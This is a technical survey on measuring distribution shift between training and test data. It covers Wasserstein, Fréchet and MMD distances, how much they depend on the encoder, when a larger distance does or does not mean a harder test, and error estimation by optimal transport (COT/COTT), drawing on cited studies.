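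Much of the sliced measure's advantage is over FID. MMD did about as well as the sliced measure at ranking five stages of a model's training and, with at least 5,000 images, at ranking levels of blur and other small changes. The sliced measure was more resistant to deliberate manipulation. Berthet and colleagues made invisible changes to 4,096 copies of one image so that the mean and covariance of their features would match those of real images. This cut FID to 11% of its original value, MMD to 12%, and the sliced measure to 31%.

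### Single features and chosen subspaces

An evaluator who knows which feature may have shifted can measure W1 on that feature alone. If the mean in the Gaussian example moves by 1 along one known feature, W1 for that feature is 1, while the baseline with 1,000 points in each sample is about 0.06. But if a shift of the same length is spread evenly over all 1,000 features, each feature's mean moves by about 0.03, which is less than the baseline.

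Testing every feature separately also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about 50 of 1,000 unchanged features would seem to have shifted. To avoid this, the evaluator can record the largest single-feature distance in each shuffle and compare the largest observed distance with these recorded values.

Searching for the direction or subspace with the largest shift requires similar care, because the search can find a shift that does not exist. In the Gaussian example without any shift, the two sample means are still √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the data would appear to shift by 1.41 along the direction between them. The evaluator should choose the direction on one half of the data and measure the distance on the other half.

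Tran and Schreuder's comparison included a test of this kind, which looks for the three-dimensional subspace with the largest Wasserstein distance. It was the most powerful test when only 2 of the 60 features had changed, even though it used half the data to find the subspace. It did much worse than slicing at telling the ball from its surface, where the difference is the same in every direction.

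## Does the distance capture the differences that matter in images and text?

Even with unlimited data, and therefore no estimation error, the Wasserstein distance could still be a poor measure of shift. It is computed from the distances that a ground metric assigns between single examples, so any faults in that metric affect even an exact calculation. If the ground metric places two photographs of the same street far apart, or a scan with a tumour right next to one without, the optimal transport plan reproduces both mistakes.

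### Pixel distance

*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of this with photographs from ImageNet. Each example has a reference photograph, a slightly altered copy that a person would consider almost the same, and an unrelated photograph. The unrelated photograph is closer to the reference in Euclidean pixel distance than the altered copy. Lighting has a similar effect, as the earlier calculation for brightness showed.

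As an extreme case, suppose a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the pattern sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The pixel distance between the original and the shifted copy is √3072 ≈ 55.4, the largest possible for images of this size. A plain grey image, with every pixel halfway between black and white, is only 27.7 from the original, so by pixel distance it is closer to the original than the shifted copy is.

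### Why blurred images seem close

Stanczuk and colleagues found the same preference for averages in photographs of faces. They took three fixed batches and computed the mean W1 from each to 100 random batches from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs:

- **Cluster centres.** They grouped the photographs into as many clusters as a batch has images and used the centre of each cluster, which looks like a blurred face. The mean distance was 39.44.
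- **The average face.** This batch repeated a single image, the average of the collection. The mean distance was 47.91.
- **Real photographs.** This batch had the largest mean distance of the three, although it came from the same distribution as the random batches.

Averaging lowers the distance because it removes detail. Two real photographs differ in hair, background and lighting, and the details of both add to the distance between them. An average has almost no details, so only the real photograph's details add to the distance between the two. If V is the mean squared distance from a random example to the average, the mean squared distance between two independent examples is 2V.

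In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 dimensions, the baseline distance between two samples from the same distribution was about 42, but the centre was only 31.6 from a typical point. A thousand copies of the centre therefore seem closer to the training sample than a thousand new examples from the training distribution do. In Stanczuk and colleagues' Gaussian tests, this reversal appeared above about 15 dimensions.

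Cluster centres come even closer to the dataset. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that the distribution on k points with the smallest W1 to a dataset puts its mass on the centres from geometric k-medians clustering. For any k points, the smallest possible W1 is the mean distance from each example to its nearest point, and this form of clustering picks the points that minimise that mean.

Estimation error explains part of the result for faces, because with unlimited photographs the real batch would be at distance 0 and the average face would not. To check whether the ground metric also contributed, Stanczuk and colleagues trained image generators to minimise the Sinkhorn divergence, which can reduce the sampling error. The images were blurred and lacked variety at every penalty from 0.01 to 100. This suggests that the ground metric contributed but does not prove it, because a small penalty leaves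 the sampling error in place and a large one makes the divergence a poor approximation of W1.

They studied image generation, in particular the Wasserstein GANs that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, and argue that these generators produce sharp images because the network meant to estimate W1 does so badly. After 300,000 training steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 photographs, such a network's estimate was about a tenth of the true value of 41.21. An evaluator who trains a network to estimate the distance could make the same error.

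The distance tends to be lower for images with less detail, which matters for measuring shift whether or not W1 is a good objective for a generator. Suppose a hospital's new scanner produces smoother images. In the Gaussian example, this could correspond to test data with a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. The true W2 is 3.16, but the empirical distance with 1,000 points on each side falls from about 42 to about 40, so the shifted data seem closer to the training sample than a new sample from the training distribution would. An evaluator should therefore also treat a distance well below the baseline between two training samples as a sign of shift.

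### Distance between feature vectors

The usual remedy is to measure distances between feature vectors. An encoder, which is a trained network, turns each example x into a vector φ(x), and the ground metric becomes

$$d(x,z) = \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(z)\|$$

A network that has learned to recognise objects has to assign the same label when an object moves by one pixel, so its later layers tend to produce similar vectors for the original and shifted images. Averaging is also less of a problem, because the vector of a blurred face need not be close to the average vector of sharp faces.

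For text, evaluators have little choice but to use a learned representation. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) point out that sequences of words have no natural ground metric that reflects meaning, so *SOL*, their method for comparing collections of text, uses vectors from a language model.

### A distance built on a network's own statistics

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured shift with the internal statistics of the network they were testing. They used ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to 50,000 ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The network was a ResNet-50, an image classifier in which many layers apply batch normalisation, subtracting each feature's mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation.

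Schneider and colleagues recomputed these means and standard deviations for each of the 95 combinations of corruption and severity. They then applied the formula for W2 between two Gaussians and ignored correlations between features, which reduces the formula to a sum over individual features.

Without a correction, features with large values would dominate this sum. They therefore divided each feature's contribution by its variance on the original images. If feature c has mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c on the original images, and μ′_c and σ′_c on the corrupted ones, the normalised distance for a layer is

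$$\widetilde{W}_2^2 = \sum_c \frac{(\mu'_c-\mu_c)^2 + (\sigma'_c-\sigma_c)^2}{\sigma_c^2}$$

Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 50 and its mean rises by 5, while another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean rises by 0.5. Before normalisation, the first contributes 25 to the squared distance and the second 0.25. After normalisation, they contribute 0.01 and 25, which reflects how unusual each change is for that feature.

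The average of this distance over all layers was closely related to the network's error rate. Within a family of corruptions, such as noise or blur, the relation was almost a straight line, but the lines differed between families. At a distance of 1.5, the line for one kind of noise gives an error rate of 39%, while the line for one kind of blur gives 56%.

Schneider and colleagues also used the line for one corruption in each family to predict the error on the other corruptions in that family. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for noise, 7 for digital changes such as JPEG compression, and 11 for both blur and weather. The distance therefore gives a rough estimate of error when the evaluator knows the kind of corruption, and a less accurate one otherwise.

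Another experiment suggests that the distance captures part of the cause of the errors. When Schneider and colleagues replaced the stored means and standard deviations with those of the corrupted images, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The same correction hardly helped when the photographs differed in content. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, the error rate fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, the error rate stayed above 99%. A difference in means and standard deviations seems to describe a change in image quality much better than a change in what the images show.

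### The result depends on the encoder

Feature vectors have no natural units, so the same shift can have very different sizes under different encoders. *AdvFD* (2026) lists the squared Fréchet distance between ImageNet's training and validation images for six encoders. The value is 0.04 for MAE, 0.60 for SigLIP, 1.68 for Inception, 5.60 for CLIP, 14.19 for DINOv2 and 56.87 for ConvNeXt.

Dividing by such a reference value makes the scales comparable, but the results can still differ between encoders. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that several image generators score below 1.68 with Inception features. This places their images closer to the training photographs than real validation photographs are, although people can still tell them from real ones. Yang and colleagues trained generators directly on Fréchet distances and reached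 0.72 with Inception features. But when they divided each encoder's distance by its value for validation images and averaged over the six encoders, the lowest average they report was 1.89, compared with 1 for real photographs.

Which of two shifts measures as larger can also depend on the encoder. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company Turocrates.ai, applied 25 alterations to 1,000 tissue images and computed the Fréchet distance from the originals with six encoders. In the table, 0 marks the alteration with the least effect on an encoder and 1 marks the one with the most, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

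| Encoder | Quarter turn | Blur | JPEG compression | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Virchow2 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| UNI2-h | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.41 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Blurring produces a larger distance than a quarter turn when measured with CONCH or Inception-v3, but a smaller one with the other four encoders. Tissue on a slide has no right way up, so a quarter turn should not matter to a diagnosis, yet only with CONCH does it produce almost no change. Five of the six encoders were trained on tissue images, so choosing an encoder trained on tissue does not guarantee that the distance reflects the differences that matter to a diagnosis.

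Bhat and colleagues also compared two collections of breast tissue, one private and one public. For each of six encoders, they divided the distance between the collections by the distance between two halves of the private collection. This ratio was 16 to 17 for CONCH, Phikon-v2 and Inception-v3, but 7 to 8 for the other three. An evaluator who allowed ratios of up to 10 would therefore accept or reject the public collection depending on the encoder.

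A few features can dominate the total. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the squared Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. The optimal plan between the two fitted Gaussians moves each point x to a point T(x), so the contribution of a direction w of length 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x - T(x)))^2\big]$$

These contributions add up to the squared distance for any complete set of perpendicular directions. Lee and Kim compared photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the squared distance. That direction runs mainly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. An evaluator who wanted to measure changes in lighting would learn little from the total squared distance, but could look at the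 contribution of a direction associated with brightness.

Their study of video shows how the task an encoder was trained on can affect what the distance measures. They made real videos flicker by adding a distortion that changes from frame to frame. With features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, directions related to the appearance of single frames contributed more to the distance than directions related to flicker. With features from VideoMAE-v2, which learned from unlabelled video, the flicker directions contributed more.

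### Text encoders disagree too

For text, the choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of distance. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, ranked 16 text generators by how far their output was from real web text, using five encoders and four measures, including the Fréchet distance, the energy distance and MMD. With the encoder fixed, the four measures gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. Changing the encoder substantially changed the ranks of several generators. Four of the 16 generators were designed to produce nonsense, which probably raised the correlations, because the measures easily separate nonsense from real text.

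The scale of the distance also depends on the encoder. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) measured how widely the sentences in a collection of scientific papers spread out in feature space, and got 0.231 with the encoder e5-large and 0.865 with all-mpnet. A limit of 0.3 on the distance between two texts would therefore mean something quite different with each encoder.

Even after choosing a language model, an evaluator has to decide how to turn a text of many words into one vector. A common choice is the model's internal vector at the last word. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words at the beginning of texts with random ones, and MAUVE, a popular measure that uses this vector, did not detect the change. Averaging the vectors of all the words avoids this problem but discards how much they vary.

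Their remedy is to treat each text as a distribution of word vectors and to compare two collections of such distributions:

1. Project all the word vectors onto a random direction, so that each text becomes a set of numbers.
2. Sort each text's numbers, which gives a curve from its lowest value to its highest.
3. Take a random weighted average along each curve, so that each text becomes a single number.
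4. Compute the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two collections of numbers, and combine the results over many random choices.

This method detected the random words at the beginning, but its result still depends on which language model supplies the vectors. Kornhardt and colleagues compare values only within one model.

### When the encoder is the model under test

Schneider and colleagues took their features from the network whose errors they wanted to explain. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) defends this choice for language models on the grounds that a separate encoder may represent text differently from the model under test. The Lipschitz bound also applies to the layers after the features, so a small feature distance limits how much the model's mean output can change.

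But outputs can be wrong even when they change little. Suppose a model gives the same vector to X-rays with and without a faint shadow on the lung. If the share of patients with the shadow rises, the feature distance is 0 and the model's answers stay the same, but more of them are wrong. The distance cannot detect a difference that is missing from the model's features, so it can miss the most dangerous shifts.

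Using the model's own features also makes it hard to compare models, because the features of different models can have different scales. Multiplying every feature in a layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves a model's answers unchanged but makes the distance 10 times as large. Normalising by the training statistics, as Schneider and colleagues do, removes the difference in scale, but the two models' features can still respond to different properties of the inputs. To find out which of two models withstands a larger shift, an evaluator needs to measure the shift with the same encoder for both.

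A similar circularity affects the evaluation of image generators. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a method that generates images starting from retrieved photographs. One of the generators in the tests, SeFi-Image, works in a space built on DINOv2 features. The method beat its rivals in all nine comparisons by Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, and in eight by MMD on CLIP features, which is the more independent measure for SeFi-Image. The exception was SeFi-Image on COCO photographs, where the method scored 0.602 and two rivals did better, with 0.559 and 0.579.

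## Does a greater distance mean a harder test?

A test set further from the training data can be harder, equally hard or easier, although evaluators who increase the distance usually want a harder test. A distance between inputs doesn't account for the model or the correct labels, which also affect difficulty.

Theory gives only an upper limit on the test loss. In *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) derive a limit similar to the Lipschitz bound, the sum of the training loss, the Wasserstein distance and a term for sampling error. They conclude that the distance is "the decisive factor for robustness", but this does not follow, because the limit can rise while the actual loss stays the same.

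Experiments are needed to show whether the loss actually rises with distance, and most of the existing ones measured shift with a quantity related to the Wasserstein distance instead of W1 itself.

### Studies that found a link

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, found a nearly linear relation between distance and difficulty in images they generated. Their generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They trained classifiers on pictures from one region of the space of random numbers and tested them on others. In one series the test region grew beyond the training region, in another it moved away without changing size, and in a third the random numbers became larger. Each series had one version resembling CIFAR-10 and one resembling ten classes of ImageNet.

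They measured shift as the mean distance from each test image to its nearest training image, which is never greater than W1. On the CIFAR-10 versions, the drop in accuracy was mostly a linear function of this mean distance.

How quickly accuracy fell with distance depended on the model. Classifiers trained on randomly altered images lost accuracy more slowly, though they still lost around 10%. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference to a small ResNet, but training it on images from the whole space removed the drop. A line fitted to one model therefore can't predict the accuracy of another. Friedman and Chowers add that a robust classifier should not lose accuracy with distance at all, since two images can have very different pixels and show the same object.

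This design favours a strong relation because each series has a single setting that raises distance and severity together. Any measure that rises with the setting would track the loss of accuracy. The measure also affects whether the relation is a straight line. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) compares two measures on vehicle data. As the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance rose sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.12, the total difference between the test and training distributions only doubled, from 12% to about 24%. If accuracy fell in a straight line against one measure, it would fall in a curve against the other.

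A link also appears in real data, though on few data points. *TabMF* (2026) uses a network to turn each table of data into one vector, then measures the distance between the training and test tables' vectors. Over nine tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of shifts in tabular data, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published drop in accuracy (1 would mean identical rankings). A second version of the network reached 0.917, and the best competing method reached 0.850. With nine tasks, swapping two neighbours in a ranking can change the correlation by 0.017, which equals the gap between the two versions.

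*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) applied the Wasserstein distance to a model's scores instead of its inputs. On six datasets, the distance between the calibration scores and the test scores had a consistently high rank correlation with the prediction sets' average loss of coverage.

That link follows almost directly from the definitions. If F(t) is the share of correct labels with scores below t in the calibration data and G(t) is that share in the test data, the change in coverage at threshold t is |F(t) − G(t)|, and W1 is the area between F and G. Computing this distance also requires the correct test labels, and an evaluator who has those can measure coverage directly. The evidence is weaker for W1 between inputs. In Liu and Prud'hommeaux's tests, greater distances went with significantly lower scores in only five of eleven languages.

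### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

*On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) gives the best-known counterexamples. Xie, Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which corrupts the test images in the same way as ImageNet-C. They measured the distance between the network's features for the training images and its features for each corrupted set.

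| Measure | Distance of one corrupted set | Distance of another | Accuracy on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 223.36 | 224.04 | 61.06% and 46.99% |
| MMD | 87.63 | 88.35 | 66.53% and 47.73% |

A 0.3% change in the Fréchet distance accompanied a loss of 14 percentage points. Xie and colleagues conclude that distance is not a reliable substitute for measured accuracy.

In their own results, averaged over three networks, the rank correlation between Fréchet distance and error was 0.970 on CIFAR-10-C, and 0.976 on similar tests for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. A straight line through the points explained 85% to 87% of the variance in error. So the Fréchet distance ranks corrupted sets well but predicts accuracy poorly, and it tends to fail where the error is high. The sets are also easier to rank because they range from faint corruptions to severe ones.

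Xie and colleagues propose measuring how far apart the classes remain. Their dispersion score groups the test images by the class that the model predicts, and finds the centre of each group in feature space. With m_j images in group j, a group centre μ_j, an overall centre μ and k classes, the score is

$$S = \log \frac{\sum_{j} m_j\, \|\mu - \mu_j\|^2}{k-1}$$

Suppose two groups of 100 images have their centres at −3 and 3 along one feature, which gives a score of log 1,800 ≈ 7.5. Adding 10 to every image along a second feature that the classifier ignores shifts the data by 10 but leaves the score at 7.5. If we instead move the centres to −1 and 1, the data shift by only 2, but the score falls to 5.3.

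The dispersion score explained 96% to 97% of the variance in error on the three benchmarks. It needs neither test labels nor training data, and it worked well with as few as 50 test images. The error had little to do with how tightly each group clustered around its own centre.

### Ten days of plankton

Corrupted benchmarks are artificial, so it is useful to test on ordinary data from a working system too. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, trained classifiers on 29,499 images from an underwater camera in the Swiss lake Greifensee, sorted into 35 classes. They then labelled images that the same camera took at the same depth on ten other days. MobileNet, a small network, correctly classified 92% of ordinary held-out images but only 77% of images from the new days.

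The change in species proportions on those days did not explain the drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated what the accuracy would have been with the new proportions if the network had kept its success rate on each class. The actual accuracy was systematically lower, so the images within each class must have changed too.

To measure that change, they described each image by 67 properties of its size, shape and colour, and reduced these to a smaller set of uncorrelated components. For each class and each component, they compared histograms of the training and test images. Their main measure was the Hellinger distance, which for bin shares p_i and q_i is

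$$D_H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

Days with a greater Hellinger distance had visibly larger drops in F1. Chen and colleagues report weaker correlations for the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance.

But the formula they print for the Wasserstein distance is

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{bins}}} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which compares each bin only with itself. Suppose there are ten bins and all the training images are in bin 1. The formula gives 0.2 whether the test images are all in bin 2 or all in bin 10, while the true W1 is one bin width in the first case and nine in the second. The formula is total variation multiplied by a constant. If their code follows it, the study shows that the Hellinger distance beat total variation and the KL divergence on ten test days, and leaves open how W1 would have done.

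These distances also require labels, because they compare images class by class. Without labels, Chen and colleagues could compare only the full sets of images, and the Hellinger distance between those sets did not correlate well with the drop in either F1 or accuracy.

### Dissimilar splits that are no harder

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) reports the broadest experiments on dissimilar test sets and describes a code library with 31 ways to split a dataset. For text, Larson and Shah turned each example into a vector with a sentence encoder, trained a linear classifier on 70% of the examples and tested it on the rest, averaging the results over ten random seeds. They applied most splitting methods to each class separately to keep the class proportions the same.

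The five datasets contain questions (TREC), film reviews (SST-2), news (AG News), requests to a digital assistant (CLINC-150) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). The top row of the table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, for a random split. The other rows show the drop from that figure in percentage points.

| Examples held out for testing | TREC | SST-2 | AG News | CLINC-150 | DBpedia |
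|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (accuracy, %) | 87.2 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Farthest from the average example | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| One side of the weakest cut through a graph of similar examples | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
| In sparse regions | 20.3 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outliers | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
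| Chosen to maximise MMD | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| With an unusual label for their cluster | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Near a classifier's decision boundary | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| A share of every cluster (control) | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The graph cut was the hardest split for TREC but did not lower accuracy on SST-2. It did separate the SST-2 data, since a classifier trained to tell the two parts apart had an AUC of 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The parts differed in sentence length, averaging 7.2 words in training and 15.3 in testing, but the sentiment classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

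Of the methods in the table, maximising MMD is the closest to maximising a Wasserstein distance. It made the text tests hardly any harder, but it lowered accuracy by 12 to 21 points on three audio datasets, 13.8 on CIFAR-100 and 11.3 on photographs of pets. The drop was only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on Fashion-MNIST. Larson and Shah's tables list the accuracy drop for each split but not its MMD, so the small drops could mean either that a large MMD is harmless on those datasets or that the approximate search found only a small one.

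The library includes a Wasserstein splitter based on the method of Søgaard and colleagues, but none of the results use it. The experiments show that dissimilar splits differ greatly in difficulty, but not where a Wasserstein split would rank.

The pattern also varies with the task. When a model scored how similar two sentences are, holding out the farthest examples multiplied the error by 1.49. When a model found names in text, holding out the farthest examples lowered F1 by 14.1 points, while the graph cut lowered it by only 1.0. When a model divided photographs into objects, holding out whole clusters lowered the score by 52.3 points, while holding out the farthest images lowered it by 9.0.

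Fully trained networks also lost accuracy. On 400,000 scanned documents, the two adversarial splits that Larson and Shah tried lowered accuracy by about 20 and 24 points for a ResNet-50, and by 12 and 15 for LayoutLMv3, which also uses the text and layout. Testing on the documents nearest the average raised the two models' accuracy by 4.1 and 2.1 points, respectively. As with any adversarial split, part of each drop comes from training without the region that the split held out.

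Even the choice of score can change how hard a split looks. When a model estimated ages from faces, the graph cut multiplied the mean error by 1.47, but the correlation between estimated and true ages fell by 47 points. Larson and Shah point out that the correlation also depends on the spread of ages, which had a standard deviation of 14.5 years in the graph cut's test set and 23.9 in a random one.

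### Why distance and difficulty come apart

A small example shows that a test set farther from the training data can be easier than a nearer one. Suppose each input has two features, and a classifier answers A if the first is negative and B if it is positive. Half of the training examples belong to class A and have a first feature of −0.1, and the other half belong to class B and have a first feature of 0.1. The second feature is 0 in every training example. The classifier labels all of these examples correctly.

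| Change to the test data | W1 between inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to the second feature | 5 | 100% |
| Add 0.2 to the first feature | 0.2 | 50% |
| Swap the labels A and B | 0 | 0% |

**Shifts that the model ignores.** Let M be the set of labelled examples that the model gets wrong, and let P(M) and Q(M) be its share of the training and test distributions. Then

$$\text{accuracy on } P - \text{accuracy on } Q = Q(M) - P(M)$$

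A shift can move any amount of probability mass any distance among the examples that the model gets right without changing its accuracy. If a shift moves mass from examples the model gets wrong to examples it gets right, the test set is easier than the training distribution, even when the distance between them is large.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses this argument to explain four cases from real tabular data: hospital readmissions of diabetics, bank marketing, credit defaults and a census dataset. Five kinds of shift detector, including one based on MMD, distinguished shifted examples from original ones with an AUC of at least 0.9. In all four cases, accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the threshold for counting a drop as harmful with 1,280 examples. Some of these drops may be real, but they are too small to distinguish from chance at that sample size.

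**Small shifts across a decision boundary.** Examples close to a decision boundary need to move only slightly to cross it. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares a shift score with the loss of performance for a model that finds tumours in tissue images, using 20 batches of images from each site absent from the original data. The score was useful for detecting that the images had changed but did not reliably predict whether performance would suffer. The paper attributes the harmful shifts to images moving towards the decision boundary or overlapping around it.

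This also partly explains why feature distances work better than pixel distances. A feature the model computes is more likely to affect its answer than a pixel is. But the last layers use some features heavily and others hardly at all, and the Fréchet distance does not weight features by their effect on the answer.

A distance between inputs does not measure changes in P(y | x), the relation between input and label. *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* (2025) divides the distance between two labelled datasets into the W1 distance between their inputs and the average W1 distance between their label distributions at the same input. Without test labels, an evaluator can compute only the first.

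The paper states that W1 between the labelled datasets never exceeds the sum of the two parts, but this is not true in general. In the earlier example, where the label equals the input and every input rises by 3, the first part is 3 and the second is 0. But the labels also rise by 3, so the full distance is 6 if the ground metric adds the two movements.

### Transport between predictions and labels

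An evaluator who wants to know the error on unlabelled data can apply optimal transport to the model's predictions instead of its inputs. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, call their method Confidence Optimal Transport (COT). It assumes that the classes occur in the same proportions in the test data as in the training data. After adjusting the model's probabilities on held-out training data so that they match its accuracy there, it works as follows:

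1. Run the model on n unlabelled test examples and record the probability that it gives to each class.
2. Take n labels in the proportions of the training data.
3. Assign one label to each example. The cost is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
4. Find the assignment with the lowest mean cost, and use that mean as the estimate of the error rate.

The cost is also a distance. Suppose a label is written as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. The largest difference between an entry of this vector and the matching entry in the model's vector of probabilities is 1 minus the probability of that class. Lu and colleagues write the result as W with an infinity sign, where the sign refers to this ground metric. The method averages the costs, so the result is a W1 distance, not the W-infinity defined earlier.

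A common alternative, average confidence, gives each example its most probable label, whatever proportions result. Suppose half of the training labels are A and half are B, and a model gives class A a probability of 0.9 for two test images and 0.8 for two others. Average confidence estimates an error of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 15%. COT has to label two of the images B, and choosing the two at 0.8 gives the lowest estimate, (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 45%. If two of the images are B, the true error is 50%, because the model predicts A for all four.

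COT's error estimate is never lower than that of average confidence, because COT minimises the same cost under an extra constraint. Lu and colleagues define the pseudo-label shift as the distance between the predicted and true class proportions, which is 0.5 in this example. They prove that if the class proportions have not changed since training, the COT estimate is at least half of this shift, however overconfident the model is.

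A few very large transport costs can distort the mean, so Lu and colleagues add a version with a threshold, COTT. They set the threshold on held-out training data so that the share of examples with costs above it equals the known error rate. They then estimate the error rate on the test data as the share of test examples with costs above the same threshold. Matching 10,000 examples takes about ten seconds, and they split larger test sets into batches.

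The table shows the mean absolute gap between estimated and true error, in percentage points. The rival method in the third column puts a threshold on the model's confidence without matching.

| Test data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.10 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.34 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes of each class | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
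| Camelyon17, tissue from new hospitals | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COTT was clearly the best on corrupted images and on new subtypes, such as a dog breed missing from the training data, but its estimate for Nonliving-26 was off by more than 10 points. On the natural shifts in the last three rows, no method was best throughout.

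The method fails when the class proportions change. Lu and colleagues say this is why COTT overestimated the error on CivilComments. In the example with four images, if all four really are A, the model makes no errors, but COT still estimates an error rate of 45%. A hospital that sees more of a disease in winter would get a false alarm about a model that works well.

COT can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose two images are A and two are B, and the model swaps them, giving the wrong class a probability of 0.95 each time. The predicted proportions are correct, so the pseudo-label shift is 0 and the guaranteed minimum doesn't help. COT estimates an error of 5%, while the true error is 100%.

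No method that uses only unlabelled data can rule out such a case, because the same inputs could have had other labels. To rule it out, an evaluator can label a random sample of the shifted data. With 400 labels, they can estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the kind of shift.
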